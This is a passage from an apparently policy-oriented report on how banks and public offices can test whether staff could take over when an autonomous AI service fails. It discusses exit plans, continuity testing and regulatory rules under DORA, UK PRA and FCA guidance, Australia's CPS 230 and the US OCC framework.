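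Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. They kept emergency care going without the usual access to patients' records, scans and test results, but hospitals canceled many appointments. Some cancer patients had to go to private hospitals for radiotherapy. The attackers released a decryption key after six days, yet it took the service until September to restore nearly all of its applications. PwC largely credited the staff's effort and improvisation for keeping care going.

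This case was easy in one respect. The clinicians had examined and treated patients every day until the attack, so they still had their skills and authority, and there were as many of them as before. They lacked information. An office that had automated its decisions as well as its records would have had to improvise with far fewer people, who would also have been out of practice.

### Fantasy documents

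Even if the health service had written a long recovery plan, it might have been of little use. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke coined the term "fantasy documents" for plans to control events that nobody knows how to control. Clarke's examples include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills and for carrying on after a nuclear war. People can write such plans without lying, by extrapolating from their experience with small, familiar problems to something quite different. The plans then reassure regulators and the public that the organization is in charge.

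The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The pipeline companies' consortium had an approved plan for a large spill, but the barge that was supposed to carry its equipment was out of service. A visit to the dock that week would have revealed this problem, which was not apparent from the plan.

A takeover plan can be realistic. A benefits office can test its plan by switching off its AI for an afternoon, whereas nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. Fifteen people can also decide 300 claims, as such offices used to do all the time. The plan becomes a fantasy when the office stops checking it but keeps showing it to auditors.

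Planning can also help even if nobody follows the plan. On September 11, 2001, New York City lost its emergency operations center when the World Trade Center building that housed it collapsed. Within days, officials set up a new one at a pier on the Hudson, where they had been about to hold an exercise on a biological attack. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied the move, found that officials had improvised much of it, but they had planned and trained together and knew whom to call.

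Planning a takeover helps because people have to work out who does what, and they remember some of it when the details turn out wrong. Only those who take part get this benefit, so if a vendor writes the plan alone and sends it to the buyer, the caseworkers gain nothing from it. A buyer should therefore want its own staff to help write the plan, and should also want somebody to test it.

### Grades of evidence

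A buyer can ask for seven kinds of evidence that people can take over the service. They differ in how much of the work people actually do. The example is again the benefits office, with invented findings.

**A vendor's assurance** is a statement, in a bid or a contract, that people can take over the service. It may help the buyer claim compensation later, and a vendor's refusal to give one is informative. But the assurance itself doesn't reveal gaps in the vendor's arrangements for a takeover, because nobody has checked for them.

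A document review compares the plan with other records. A reviewer who checks the plan's list of 15 caseworkers against the payroll might find that four have left, and the office's legal delegations might show that the other 11 can decide only appeals. The review takes a day or two and catches plans that have gone out of date.

**A tabletop exercise** is a discussion in which staff talk through an imagined failure without operating anything. It is a good way to find confusion about authority, such as three managers who each thought one of the others could switch off the AI at 6 p.m. on a Friday. It doesn't reveal loss of skill well, because a caseworker who used to decide 20 claims a day will sincerely say she still can, even if she has lost the ability.

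**A component test** tries out one part of the plan in practice. The office can export its data and open the files on a computer the vendor doesn't control. It can have each caseworker log in, or use the stop function on a test copy of the service and check that the AI stops. Opening the export might show that it contains every claimant's documents but no record of the payments the AI had half finished, a gap few people would notice by reading a description of the export.

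Offices can test a part of skill in the same way. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) suggests that employers insert random errors into the work of staff who use AI, to see whether they catch them. This covers only part of the skill because catching an error in a finished decision is easier than making the decision. The test also needs many cases to detect a decline. In an example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a person's score for telling faulty cases from sound ones falls by 0.37 points per period. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures that score only to about 0.8 points, so it could easily miss the decline. The office would have to repeat the test or pool the results of several caseworkers.

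**A simulation with real staff** has the caseworkers do the whole job on copies of old claims, without the AI, so the office can measure how many they decide. If each decides 13 claims a day instead of 20, 15 people decide 195, and the office needs 24 people to reach its minimum of 300. A simulation is also the safest way to rehearse harmful operation, because the organizers can plant hundreds of wrong decisions for the staff to find and correct without hurting a claimant. But it leaves out some of the real work, because the evidence for old claims has already arrived and nobody telephones to ask where the money is. Bainbridge's objection also applies, since organizers can't simulate a fault they don't know about.

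An announced live exercise switches off the AI for real claims at an agreed time. The caseworkers then have to deal with whatever the AI left unfinished that morning, and with other departments that expected its output. However, managers who know the date can cancel leave and bring back a retired expert, and the vendor can have its best engineers standing by, so the exercise shows what the office can do when it is ready.

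**An unannounced live exercise** removes that advantage. It might show that only nine of the 15 caseworkers are at work on an ordinary Friday, and that two of those have forgotten their passwords. It is also the most likely to delay someone's rent money. The office could limit this risk by turning off the AI for only a small share of claims and keeping it ready to resume, but that won't test whether there are enough people for the full load.

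The table gives my judgment of which gaps each form of evidence can expose if the organizers do it well.

| Evidence | Authority | Access and data | Unfinished work | Skill | Enough people, in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's assurance | No | No | No | No | No |
| Document review | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Tabletop exercise | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Component test | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
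| Simulation with real staff | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Announced live exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Unannounced live exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The later rows aren't better for every purpose. A live exercise on a quiet day may include no difficult claims, while a simulation can include many. It also makes little sense to switch off a live service to test passwords that somebody could have tried beforehand. A sensible office would start with the simple checks, fix any problems, and use a live exercise to test what is left.

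The result also depends on who takes part. If the vendor's engineers quietly repair data exports and answer the caseworkers' questions during the exercise, the office has tested only whether it can handle an outage with the vendor's help. To learn whether it could keep operating if the vendor went bankrupt, it has to run the exercise without them.

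## Exit plans in banking rules

Banks in the European Union and the UK must plan how they would leave any supplier they depend on for important work, and regulators want them to test the plan. These duties cover AI services as well as older software. But a bank can leave one AI service by moving to another, so it can have a good exit plan in which no human takes over the work.

### What EU law requires

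The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28(8) requires exit plans for digital services that support a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with financial law. Loan decisions would normally count, so a bank would need an exit plan for an autonomous lending service, but probably not for a chatbot that helps customers find the nearest branch.

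The bank must be able to leave a vendor without disrupting its business, weakening its regulatory compliance, or harming the continuity and quality of its service to customers. It must plan for the vendor failing, the service getting worse, and the bank having to end the contract, for example because the vendor has seriously breached it. It needs contingency measures to keep the business running if any of these happens. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house.

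Read literally, Article 28(8) sets a very high standard, because a week without loan decisions is a disruption, however smoothly the bank then moves to a new vendor. A supervisor therefore has grounds to ask who or what would decide loans during that week. The bank could name a second AI service, its own software or its loan officers.

DORA requires the exit plan to be comprehensive, documented, periodically reviewed and "sufficiently tested". Under Article 4(2), the amount of testing depends on the firm's size, its risks and the complexity of its business, but DORA doesn't list the tests that would be enough.

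Delegated Regulation 2024/1773 requires a bank's policy to call for a documented exit plan for each contract and periodic tests of that plan (Springlex, *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements*). The bank must take account of persistent interruptions, failed service and an unexpected end to the contract. The plan must be "realistic, feasible, based on plausible scenarios and reasonable assumptions", and its timetable must fit the contract's termination terms. A plan to replace a vendor in three months would fail this requirement if the contract let the vendor leave after one month.

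### How long the old service keeps running

Article 30(3)(f) requires contracts for critical or important functions to include exit terms with a transition period, during which the vendor keeps providing the service while the bank moves to another provider or an in-house solution. The period must be long enough for the complexity of the service.

How much this helps depends on a simple subtraction:

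gap = time the bank needs to get a replacement running − time the old service keeps running

Suppose a bank needs 120 days to replace its autonomous lending service. If the contract guarantees 180 more days of service and the vendor honors it, service continues without a gap, and an AI system can decide every loan throughout. If the vendor goes bankrupt and its servers shut down on the first day, the gap is 120 days, because the vendor has no staff left to provide the service it guaranteed. DORA also requires the contract to cover the return of the bank's data in an accessible format if the vendor becomes insolvent. The data helps the bank set up a replacement, but the bank still needs another way to decide loans in the meantime.

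A solvent vendor may also promise to keep a service running for longer than it can guarantee. If it rents its AI model from a developer that can end access on 30 days' notice, its promise of 180 days depends on the developer, which hasn't agreed to that period. The cloud outsourcing guide from the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, addresses this problem by recommending that subcontractors supporting critical functions accept the same obligations as the provider. A large AI developer may well refuse to do this for one vendor's banking customers.

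The guide also warns that a cloud provider has the technical ability to cut off any customer at any moment, leaving neither the bank nor another provider able to resume the service. The ECB advises banks to plan for this. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in a similar way in June 2026.

Under Article 30 of DORA, the contract must also require the vendor to test its own contingency plans and to cooperate when the bank runs a threat-led penetration test, in which specialists imitate a real cyberattack. The contract doesn't have to require the vendor to help test the bank's exit plan. A bank can ask for this, since the article sets only a minimum, but a vendor can refuse and still sign a contract with every term DORA requires.

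### What the UK regulator expects

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers in the UK. Its supervisory statement SS2/21, *Outsourcing and third party risk management*, has been in force since March 2022 and explains how it expects them to follow its rules on outsourcing. Chapter 10 mainly concerns disruption and stressed exits. It treats a stressed exit as a last resort when other continuity measures can't handle a problem such as a supplier's insolvency.

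Under paragraph 10.10, firms should document their plans for a stressed exit and have them "tested as far as possible". They should start planning before they sign the contract and, under paragraph 10.18, seek to test the plan as soon as they practically can. Early testing makes particular sense for an autonomous service because, in the first few months, a bank can still call on people who recently did the work and would notice what the plan leaves out. The PRA doesn't give this reason.

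Once the service is running, the firm should keep testing its plans, with more attention to the riskier ones. Paragraph 10.19 adds that firms and their suppliers "should commit to support the testing of such plans". DORA's list of contract terms leaves out this help with exit tests. However, the commitment binds a vendor only if the bank gets it into the contract.

Under paragraph 10.23, firms should define a successful exit by measurable criteria, such as cost, functionality, time and the firm's impact tolerances. (An impact tolerance is the greatest disruption to an important service that a firm may allow.) For example, a bank could define success as "the replacement decides 900 loan applications a day within 30 days of the failure". A test could disprove this claim. Like human takeover capacity, the claim includes a level of output and a time limit, but it doesn't identify any people.

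Paragraph 10.24 calls only for "reasonable steps" to test exit plans, and allows tests to vary with the service. In one of its examples, a firm that keeps copies of its cloud data elsewhere may concentrate on checking that the two sets of data match. This check is useful, but a bank could do it every month without learning whether it can operate without the vendor.

These expectations may not cover some AI purchases. Chapter 10 applies to "material outsourcing", and SS2/21 gives off-the-shelf machine learning models as a possible example of something that isn't outsourcing. A bank that buys a model and runs it with its own staff might therefore fall outside the chapter, though the PRA would still expect equally robust controls if the purchase was important. A vendor that decides loans on the bank's behalf does meet the PRA's definition of outsourcing, because it performs work the bank would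 otherwise do.

### Bringing the work in-house

The PRA has no preferred form of exit. It lists bringing the service back in-house, moving it to another provider, and "any other viable methods". DORA also accepts another provider or an in-house solution. Under both sets of rules, a bank that installs its own AI lending system has brought the work in-house, even if no loan officer sees an application.

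The ECB's guide covers staffing in more detail. It says a bank should check that it has the staff its exit plan requires, whether employees or outsiders, and walk through the tasks to make sure those people can do them. But the tasks involve moving a cloud service, such as exporting data and rebuilding applications, and are mostly done by engineers, so a bank could pass all these checks even if it had no loan officers left.

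The PRA came closest to addressing who would do the work in 2019, when it reviewed insurers' contingency plans for the failure of a supplier that administered their policies. The good practices it found included considering, when an insurer planned to take the work back, whether it would need more staff and where they would be based. Another was a contract that provided for the supplier's employees to transfer to the insurer under UK employment law.

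Transferring staff works well when people do most of the supplier's work. If 200 clerks administer an insurer's policies, the insurer can take on the clerks and their skills. If an AI system does the same work and eight engineers maintain it, the insurer gets eight engineers who may never have handled a claim. If the staff-transfer term in the contract stays the same while the vendor automates the service, it will gradually stop providing a fallback.

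### From a walk-through to a trial migration

The ECB's guide sets an "in-depth desktop review" by staff who understand cloud technology as the minimum test of a bank's exit plan. It also recommends periodic tests of the most critical steps in a migration, and a check of the whole plan by someone who didn't write it. That person can be a bank employee, so a bank can follow the guide without an outsider observing any test.

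Suppose a bank's autonomous lending service decides 1,000 applications each working day, and the bank's exit plan is to move to a second AI vendor. A walk-through of the plan, like a tabletop exercise, might reveal that one step requires an encryption key that only the current vendor holds. It is less likely to reveal that a step takes longer than the plan allows.

The bank could next export its loan data and load it into the second vendor's system. The export might take nine days when the plan allows two. To test a stressed exit, the bank should also try this with only the previous night's backup and no help from the current vendor.

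A trial migration goes further. For a week, the bank sends copies of all its loan applications to the second vendor, while the current service keeps making the real decisions. If the two services disagree on 8% of the week's 5,000 applications, someone who knows how to decide a loan has to work out which service was right in those 400 cases. So even switching from one AI system to another can depend on human skill, at least if the bank wants to know that the replacement makes lawful decisions.

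The bank could then let the second vendor decide a small share of real applications, perhaps 50 a day. This would reveal problems that tests on copies can't, such as customers who never receive their decision letters. A complete switch would be the most convincing test, but also the most expensive and disruptive.

A bank could pass all these tests without establishing who would make loan decisions in the first 120 days after a sudden failure. The ECB expects continuity measures to keep a service going in the short term and exit plans to do so in the long term. If people are the bank's short-term fallback, the bank has to test that fallback separately. A trial migration can shorten that period, or show that it is longer than the bank thought, but it doesn't show that people can make the decisions in the meantime.

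### Software escrow

The PRA suggests escrow as one of several temporary measures that could keep an important service going after a disruption or a stressed exit. In software escrow, a vendor deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs, usually the vendor's bankruptcy or failure to support the product.

A deposit may be incomplete or out of date, so escrow companies also sell verification. In a basic check, they confirm that the expected files are there and can be opened. In a thorough one, engineers build the program from the deposit on a clean computer and check that it runs. A successful build is good evidence that a competent team could rebuild that version of the program, but weaker evidence that the bank's own staff could, unless they do the rebuilding.

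Verification proves less when the product depends on an AI model hosted on someone else's servers. A lending vendor that rents its model can deposit its own code, instructions and settings, but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, because they belong to the developer. The rebuilt program would start normally but receive an error when it sent a loan application to the developer's servers, because the account belonged to the bankrupt vendor.

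The bank could avoid this by opening its own account with the developer in advance and having the escrow company's engineers use it in the verification. This would work as long as the developer kept offering the same model. It wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, because Anthropic had disabled the model for all its customers. An escrow agreement that releases the code if the vendor goes bankrupt might not have taken effect either, since the vendor was still in business.

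A vendor that owns its model, or uses one whose developer has published the weights, can deposit everything. The bank then needs suitable computers and engineers to run it. A good verification would measure how long the bank's own team took to get the system working and compare the rebuilt system's decisions with the live service's on the same applications.

Even a perfect result would show only that the bank can run the AI system without the vendor. If the bank wanted to leave because the system was refusing loans unlawfully, escrow would give it another copy of the same system. The bank would still need people, or a different system, to make acceptable decisions.

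### What supervisors have found

The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) shows how hard banks think it would be to leave their suppliers. It covers 109 large banks, which had 10,427 contracts with outside providers for critical functions. About half of these contracts supported time-critical work. Banks reported that they couldn't take the work back in-house for 20% of the contracts and couldn't replace the provider for 5%.

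A year later, the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reported a broader measure that also counted exits that were difficult but possible. By this measure, 82% of critical functions outsourced to external providers were difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80% the year before. Banks said 95% of those functions would also be difficult or impossible to take back. This implies that about 78% of the critical functions were hard to exit by either route.

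These ratings raise doubts about whether banks can leave a vendor without disruption, as DORA requires. They don't show that banks were breaking the law, because the data come from the end of 2023, before DORA applied, and a difficult exit may still be possible with enough preparation. Banks also supplied the ratings themselves. Still, given these ratings, a plan that assumes a quick move to a new vendor is hard to believe without a test.

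The 2024 register also recorded whether contracts complied with European outsourcing guidelines, and by the banks' own assessment, 12% of contracts for critical functions didn't. The ECB's *Rise in outsourcing calls for attention* (2024) reports that banks hadn't audited 60% of these contracts in three years and hadn't properly assessed the risks of 20%. The register doesn't show why the contracts fell short, including how many lacked an exit plan or had one the bank had never tested.

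More recent findings are just as broad. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses in cybersecurity and computing at 92% of lenders. A bank could be counted in that 92% for slow security updates and still have an excellent exit plan. The ECB's previous review (ECB, 2025) found problems with the continuity of banks' computer systems but also gave no figure for exit plans.

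Supervisors have started to examine banks' exit strategies more directly. The consulting firm KPMG reports that they have carried out inspections under DORA in countries including Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece, which cover exit strategies and focus more than earlier inspections did on whether a bank's arrangements work in practice. The ECB's program also includes a close review of how well banks could cope with disruption at their cloud providers, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. These inspections could eventually show how many banks have tested their exit plans. No published ECB figure does so yet, and neither the 82% nor the 92% is the share of plans that are missing or untested.

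### Whether a full test is worth the cost

The costs and risks of a full exit test could easily outweigh its benefits. The bank has to pay a second vendor, connect it to the bank's systems, and copy customers' financial records to another company, where they could also be stolen. The PRA recognizes this danger and tells firms to manage the risks a test creates. A vendor with 100 banking customers might also have to support 100 tests, and would pass the cost on to the banks.

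The industry made similar complaints about the ECB's draft cloud guide. The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2025) records that AFME, a trade association for European financial markets, accused the ECB of trying to "gold plate" existing requirements. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the likelihood of its own failure "incredibly remote".

AWS may well be right about its own finances, but a small company that has built a lending service on someone else's model is much more likely to fail. A bank can also lose a service while every company in the supply chain is solvent, as Anthropic's customers did. A harder problem is that the bank may have no way to leave, and even an expensive test would only confirm this. It would do better to learn this before it signs the contract, which is when both the ECB and the PRA want it to start planning.

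DORA requires sufficient testing given the firm's size and risks, and the PRA asks for reasonable steps, so neither regime requires the full test against which the objection is strongest. When Luxembourg's bankers complained that the draft guide applied proportionality inconsistently, the ECB replied that banks may rely on proportionality when they follow the guide. A small bank that uses AI to sort its mail could reasonably do only a desktop review.

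Proportionality can also require more testing. Article 28(1)(b) of DORA requires firms to consider how important the service is and how its loss would affect their customers. Under SS2/21, proportionality also depends on the importance of the outsourced work as well as the size of the firm. A large bank that lets an AI system make nearly all its loan decisions would struggle to justify a desktop review, given either its size or the importance of the system. It could still run a trial migration with copies of loan applications instead of a full switch, and would learn most of what it needed to know.

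An exercise with people may be cheaper than either. Twenty loan officers could spend a day at the bank deciding copies of old loan applications, which would cost 20 days' pay and some preparation. The bank wouldn't need a second vendor or have to send customers' records anywhere. If its exit plan relies on those officers to take over, it would be hard to argue that the exercise is disproportionate. But neither DORA nor SS2/21 prevents a bank from avoiding the exercise by writing a plan that relies on a second AI system instead.

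## Continuity tests and bank supervisors' guidance on AI

Exit plans cover leaving a vendor, but a bank also has to keep serving its customers after a service fails and before a replacement is ready. Regulators in the UK, the EU and Australia require financial firms to test whether they can do this. These tests come closer than the exit rules to checking whether humans can take over, because they start from a service that has already failed, but a bank can pass most of them by switching to another machine.

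### How a UK bank sets an impact tolerance

A UK bank must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. The PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements* put the tolerance at the first point where a disruption would endanger the bank's own soundness or, for the largest banks, the stability of the UK financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, puts it at the point where customers would suffer intolerable harm. A bank may therefore have two tolerances for one service. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to ensure they could stay within their tolerances.

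A bank sets tolerances only for the services it lists, and the PRA expects "a relatively short list of external-facing services". A bank might list payments but not new loans, reasoning that most people can wait a week for a loan. Its autonomous lending service would then have no tolerance and need no test under these rules.

Suppose that a bank also uses an autonomous service to help customers who are locked out of their accounts, and that 600 of them ask for help each day. (The numbers are invented.) A customer who can't get at their money may soon be unable to buy food, so the bank lists this service and decides that nobody should wait more than two days. If the AI system fails and employees take over at once, a formula gives the time before the first customer waits too long:

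time until first breach = tolerance × requests per day ÷ (requests per day − requests staff decide per day)

The formula assumes that requests arrive steadily and staff take them in order.

| Staff | Requests each decides per day | Days until the first customer waits too long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 12 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 12 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 12 | Never |

Twenty people who each decide 12 requests a day give the bank only about one and a third extra days. Forty people give it eight extra days, because the queue then grows much more slowly.

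### Severe but plausible failures

The PRA requires a firm to run regular scenario tests of whether it can stay within its tolerance "in the event of a severe but plausible disruption". The PRA's *Scenario Testing* requires the scenarios to vary in nature, severity and duration. The FCA has matching rules, which the Investment Association (2024), a trade body for fund managers, covers in its guidance on testing.

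The bank might choose a scenario in which the vendor's AI system is down for three days. If the plan lists 20 people who each handle 12 requests a day, a manager working from it will conclude that the bank passes with a few hours to spare. But if the bank tests those 20 people on copies of old requests, it may find that they now decide only eight a day each. In that case, the first breach comes after 2.7 days, and about 160 customers have waited too long by the end of the third day.

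Either exercise could count as a scenario test. The FCA's guidance mentions paper-based tests, simulations and tests on live systems, and lets the firm choose. The PRA expects testing to become more sophisticated over time, so a bank that has done only paper tests since 2022 will probably have trouble defending them. If a firm finds it can't stay within a tolerance, the PRA expects it to act and is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse.

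Three days is also a mild scenario. In 2026, companies that used Anthropic's Fable 5 model lost it for more than two weeks, long enough for even 40 employees to breach the tolerance. A bank would now find it hard to call such a loss implausible. The FCA's guidance suggests testing for the loss of a supplier's service and for the loss of key people. For an autonomous service, the bank should test these together, because half the people who could replace the AI may leave and hardly anyone will notice while it is working.

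The PRA also requires a firm to document the "necessary people, processes, technology, facilities and information" behind each important service. A supervisor could use this rule to ask who would deal with locked-out customers if the AI system failed. But the tolerance concerns only the result, so the bank complies if a second AI system keeps every wait under two days, even if none of its employees could do the work.

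Impact tolerances work less well when a system keeps running but causes harm. If an AI system starts refusing genuine customers but still answers every request within minutes, a tolerance based on waiting time registers no disruption. Switching the system off makes the queue grow and may cause the bank to breach its tolerance, so a manager who watches only waiting time has a reason to leave the harmful system running. The bank could fix this by counting wrongly refused customers as still waiting, since the rules allow measures besides time.

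Regulators usually learn about these tests from written accounts. Firms must write a self-assessment, which their boards approve and regulators can request, according to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*. It must cover the scenarios and the assumptions behind them, so a supervisor could at least see whether the figure of 12 requests a day came from an exercise or from a manager's memory.

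### Yearly tests under DORA

Article 11 of DORA requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and after a substantive change to systems that support a critical or important function. The duty to test after a change suits autonomous services well. For example, if a lending vendor starts letting its AI decide difficult applications that it used to send to a person, the bank has good reason to test again, but it may not know about the change unless the vendor tells it.

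Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 adds detail and is the closest EU law comes to testing people. It requires continuity tests to challenge the assumptions behind the plan and to check whether the firm's staff and suppliers can respond adequately. The scenarios include a supplier's insolvency and the absence of a critical number of staff. A bank whose plan relies on loan officers therefore has to check that they can do what the plan expects of them. If the plan relies on a second AI service, the bank may instead have to check the engineers who switch it on.

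Articles 24 to 27 mainly concern the technology. Firms must test the systems behind critical or important functions every year, using methods such as vulnerability scans, source code reviews and end-to-end tests. Authorities also select larger firms that must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Article 27 sets standards for the testers, who attack live systems while most of the bank's defenders don't know it is an exercise. EU law therefore already accepts unannounced tests on working banks. These tests are meant to find out whether criminals could get in and whether the defenders would notice, which has little to do with whether anyone could decide loans by hand.

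Article 30(3) requires contracts to make vendors test their own contingency plans, but this requirement adds little. A lending vendor could comply by moving its AI system to another data center one night, without the bank's loan officers handling any loan applications.

### Australia's minimum service level

Australia's standard CPS 230 has applied to banks, insurers and pension funds since July 2025. For each critical operation, a firm must set a maximum disruption time, a maximum data loss and the minimum service level it will maintain under alternative arrangements. Neither the UK rules nor DORA requires a minimum service level in that form. For the locked-out customers, a bank might promise at least 240 decisions a day while the AI is off, a figure that an exercise could easily disprove.

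CPS 230 requires firms to maintain the capabilities their continuity plans need, including access to people. They must test the plans against severe but plausible scenarios, including the failure of an important supplier, with an exercise every year. The regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), can also require firms to test a scenario it chooses. APRA could tell a bank to rehearse a week without its AI vendor or any other AI system, which would leave people as the only fallback. The standard doesn't require such a test, so an Australian bank can choose a machine to deliver its minimum service level unless APRA requires otherwise.

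### Suppliers that regulators oversee directly

Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report on incidents under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Many banks depend on the same few suppliers, and no single bank can do much to change how a large cloud company operates. The EU and the UK have therefore given regulators some direct power over suppliers designated as critical.

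The European authorities designated 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who jointly directs the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but nobody has set a timetable.

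An overseer can demand information from a designated company, inspect it and recommend changes. It can penalize a company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but a company that rejects a recommendation mainly risks publicity. In serious cases, national authorities can also make banks stop using the service. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list of designated companies includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

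The UK designated four cloud providers as critical third parties in July 2026 and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17. None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer, though Google Cloud, one of the original four, sells access to Google's own AI models. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system, and that the government expects the list to stay short.

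Designated suppliers in the UK have to test whether they can keep those services going through a severe but plausible disruption, and rehearse their response to incidents with some of the firms that use them. These duties apply even if the supplier's contracts don't mention testing. If the UK designated a large AI developer, regulators could examine how it would handle the sudden withdrawal of a model that hundreds of banks' vendors rely on. A small company that sells a lending service to 30 banks will probably never be important enough to designate. A developer can only show that it can restore its model. Both regimes leave each bank responsible for its own continuity, so it is up to the bank to determine whether its staff could manage without the model.

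### What regulators fined TSB for

The case of TSB, a British bank, shows what regulators do when preparations fail. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records from a system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. Sabis, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, built and ran the new system with help from dozens of subcontractors. The data arrived safely, but the system didn't work properly. Customers couldn't use online banking, and the problems affected every branch, so people who went to a counter instead often couldn't do their banking there either. TSB had 5.2 million customers and didn't return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation.

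In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. According to their final notices, the bank had failed to organize and control the move properly and to manage the risks of outsourcing it. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised Sabis adequately, including by getting enough assurance that Sabis was ready to run the system.

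A bank therefore can't defend itself by saying that its supplier promised to be ready, which should worry a bank that has only a vendor's word that people can take over an autonomous service. But the regulators acted more than four years after customers suffered, and they applied older rules because the duty to test impact tolerances didn't exist in 2018. They also penalized TSB for how it prepared and oversaw the move, not for lacking staff who could serve customers without the system. TSB had plenty of staff in its branches, but they needed the same system as the customers did.

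The TSB fines don't show that regulators would punish a bank that had merely neglected to rehearse a takeover, if nothing had yet gone wrong.

### American guidance on "super intelligence"

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners, on November 4, 2026. The title comes from the government's new name for AI. The name covers everything previously called artificial intelligence, so it doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. According to the OCC, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

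The framework covers continuity under resilience, where the OCC refers to recovering from failures "while continuing critical business processes". For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank "may document and test" how it would suspend the system, continue the work and recover, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The summary adds that this may include "fallback processes", which is the closest the framework comes to a manual fallback. In such a process, either loan officers or another AI system could take over the work.

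The word "may" leaves the decision with the bank. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner could still ask a bank how it would decide loans without its AI system, but if the bank had no answer, the examiner couldn't cite the framework as a rule it had broken.

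The framework also describes people who watch a system as it works and have the "authority and practical ability to intervene". They could halt a harmful system but might not be able to decide the next thousand applications themselves.

In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their 15-year-old guidance on the risks of banks' models. The new guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism" and leaves out generative AI and AI agents. It would cover a conventional statistical model that scores borrowers, but not an agent that reads borrowers' documents, questions them and decides whether to lend. A bank that replaces the model with the agent therefore moves from the April guidance to the November framework, and neither requires it to test a fallback.

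An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes: "not the committee, not the function, the human". A bank should be able to do this, but it would also need a list of everyone who could do each agent's work and a recent test of whether they still can.

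In 2024 the OCC added a testing standard to its guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from severe stress, and considered annual tests appropriate, according to Global Relay's *OCC revises guidelines on recovery planning standards for certain banks*. It withdrew the guidelines before the January 2027 testing deadline for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. The plans concerned the survival of the whole bank, so the withdrawal wouldn't directly affect a test of one AI service, but it suggests that the OCC is unlikely to require a takeover test soon.

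State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that these agencies' umbrella group published in September 2026 for state examiners to use when they inspect AI. These materials could matter more to a small bank than anything the OCC issues. But like the OCC's framework, they are optional for examiners, and they don't by themselves require a bank to run a test.

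Because so little is required of them, American banks' preparations depend largely on their own caution. A Wolters Kluwer survey found that 72% of banks lacked "kill switches" and failure reporting for AI models (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared, and how far the figure applies to banks in general depends on which ones answered. The figure also combines a way to stop a model with a way to report its failures. Even a bank in the other 28% may have no one to do the work after it stops the model.

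### Guidance in the UK, the EU and Singapore

The UK's rules on impact tolerances apply to AI as they do to any other technology. If an AI system supports an important business service, the bank must test whether it can keep that service within its tolerance when the system fails. The PRA's closest requirement to a human fallback is that banks document the people a service needs. These duties already affect many outside suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the AI systems that matter most to financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

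European supervisors likewise rely on DORA's yearly tests. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. In a speech in the fall of 2026, ECB president Christine Lagarde said that most uses still involve limited autonomy, but that agents are starting to take on more discretion. This is a good time to test a human fallback, because at most of these banks the people who know the work are probably still doing it. The speech was a warning and did not require banks to run such a test.

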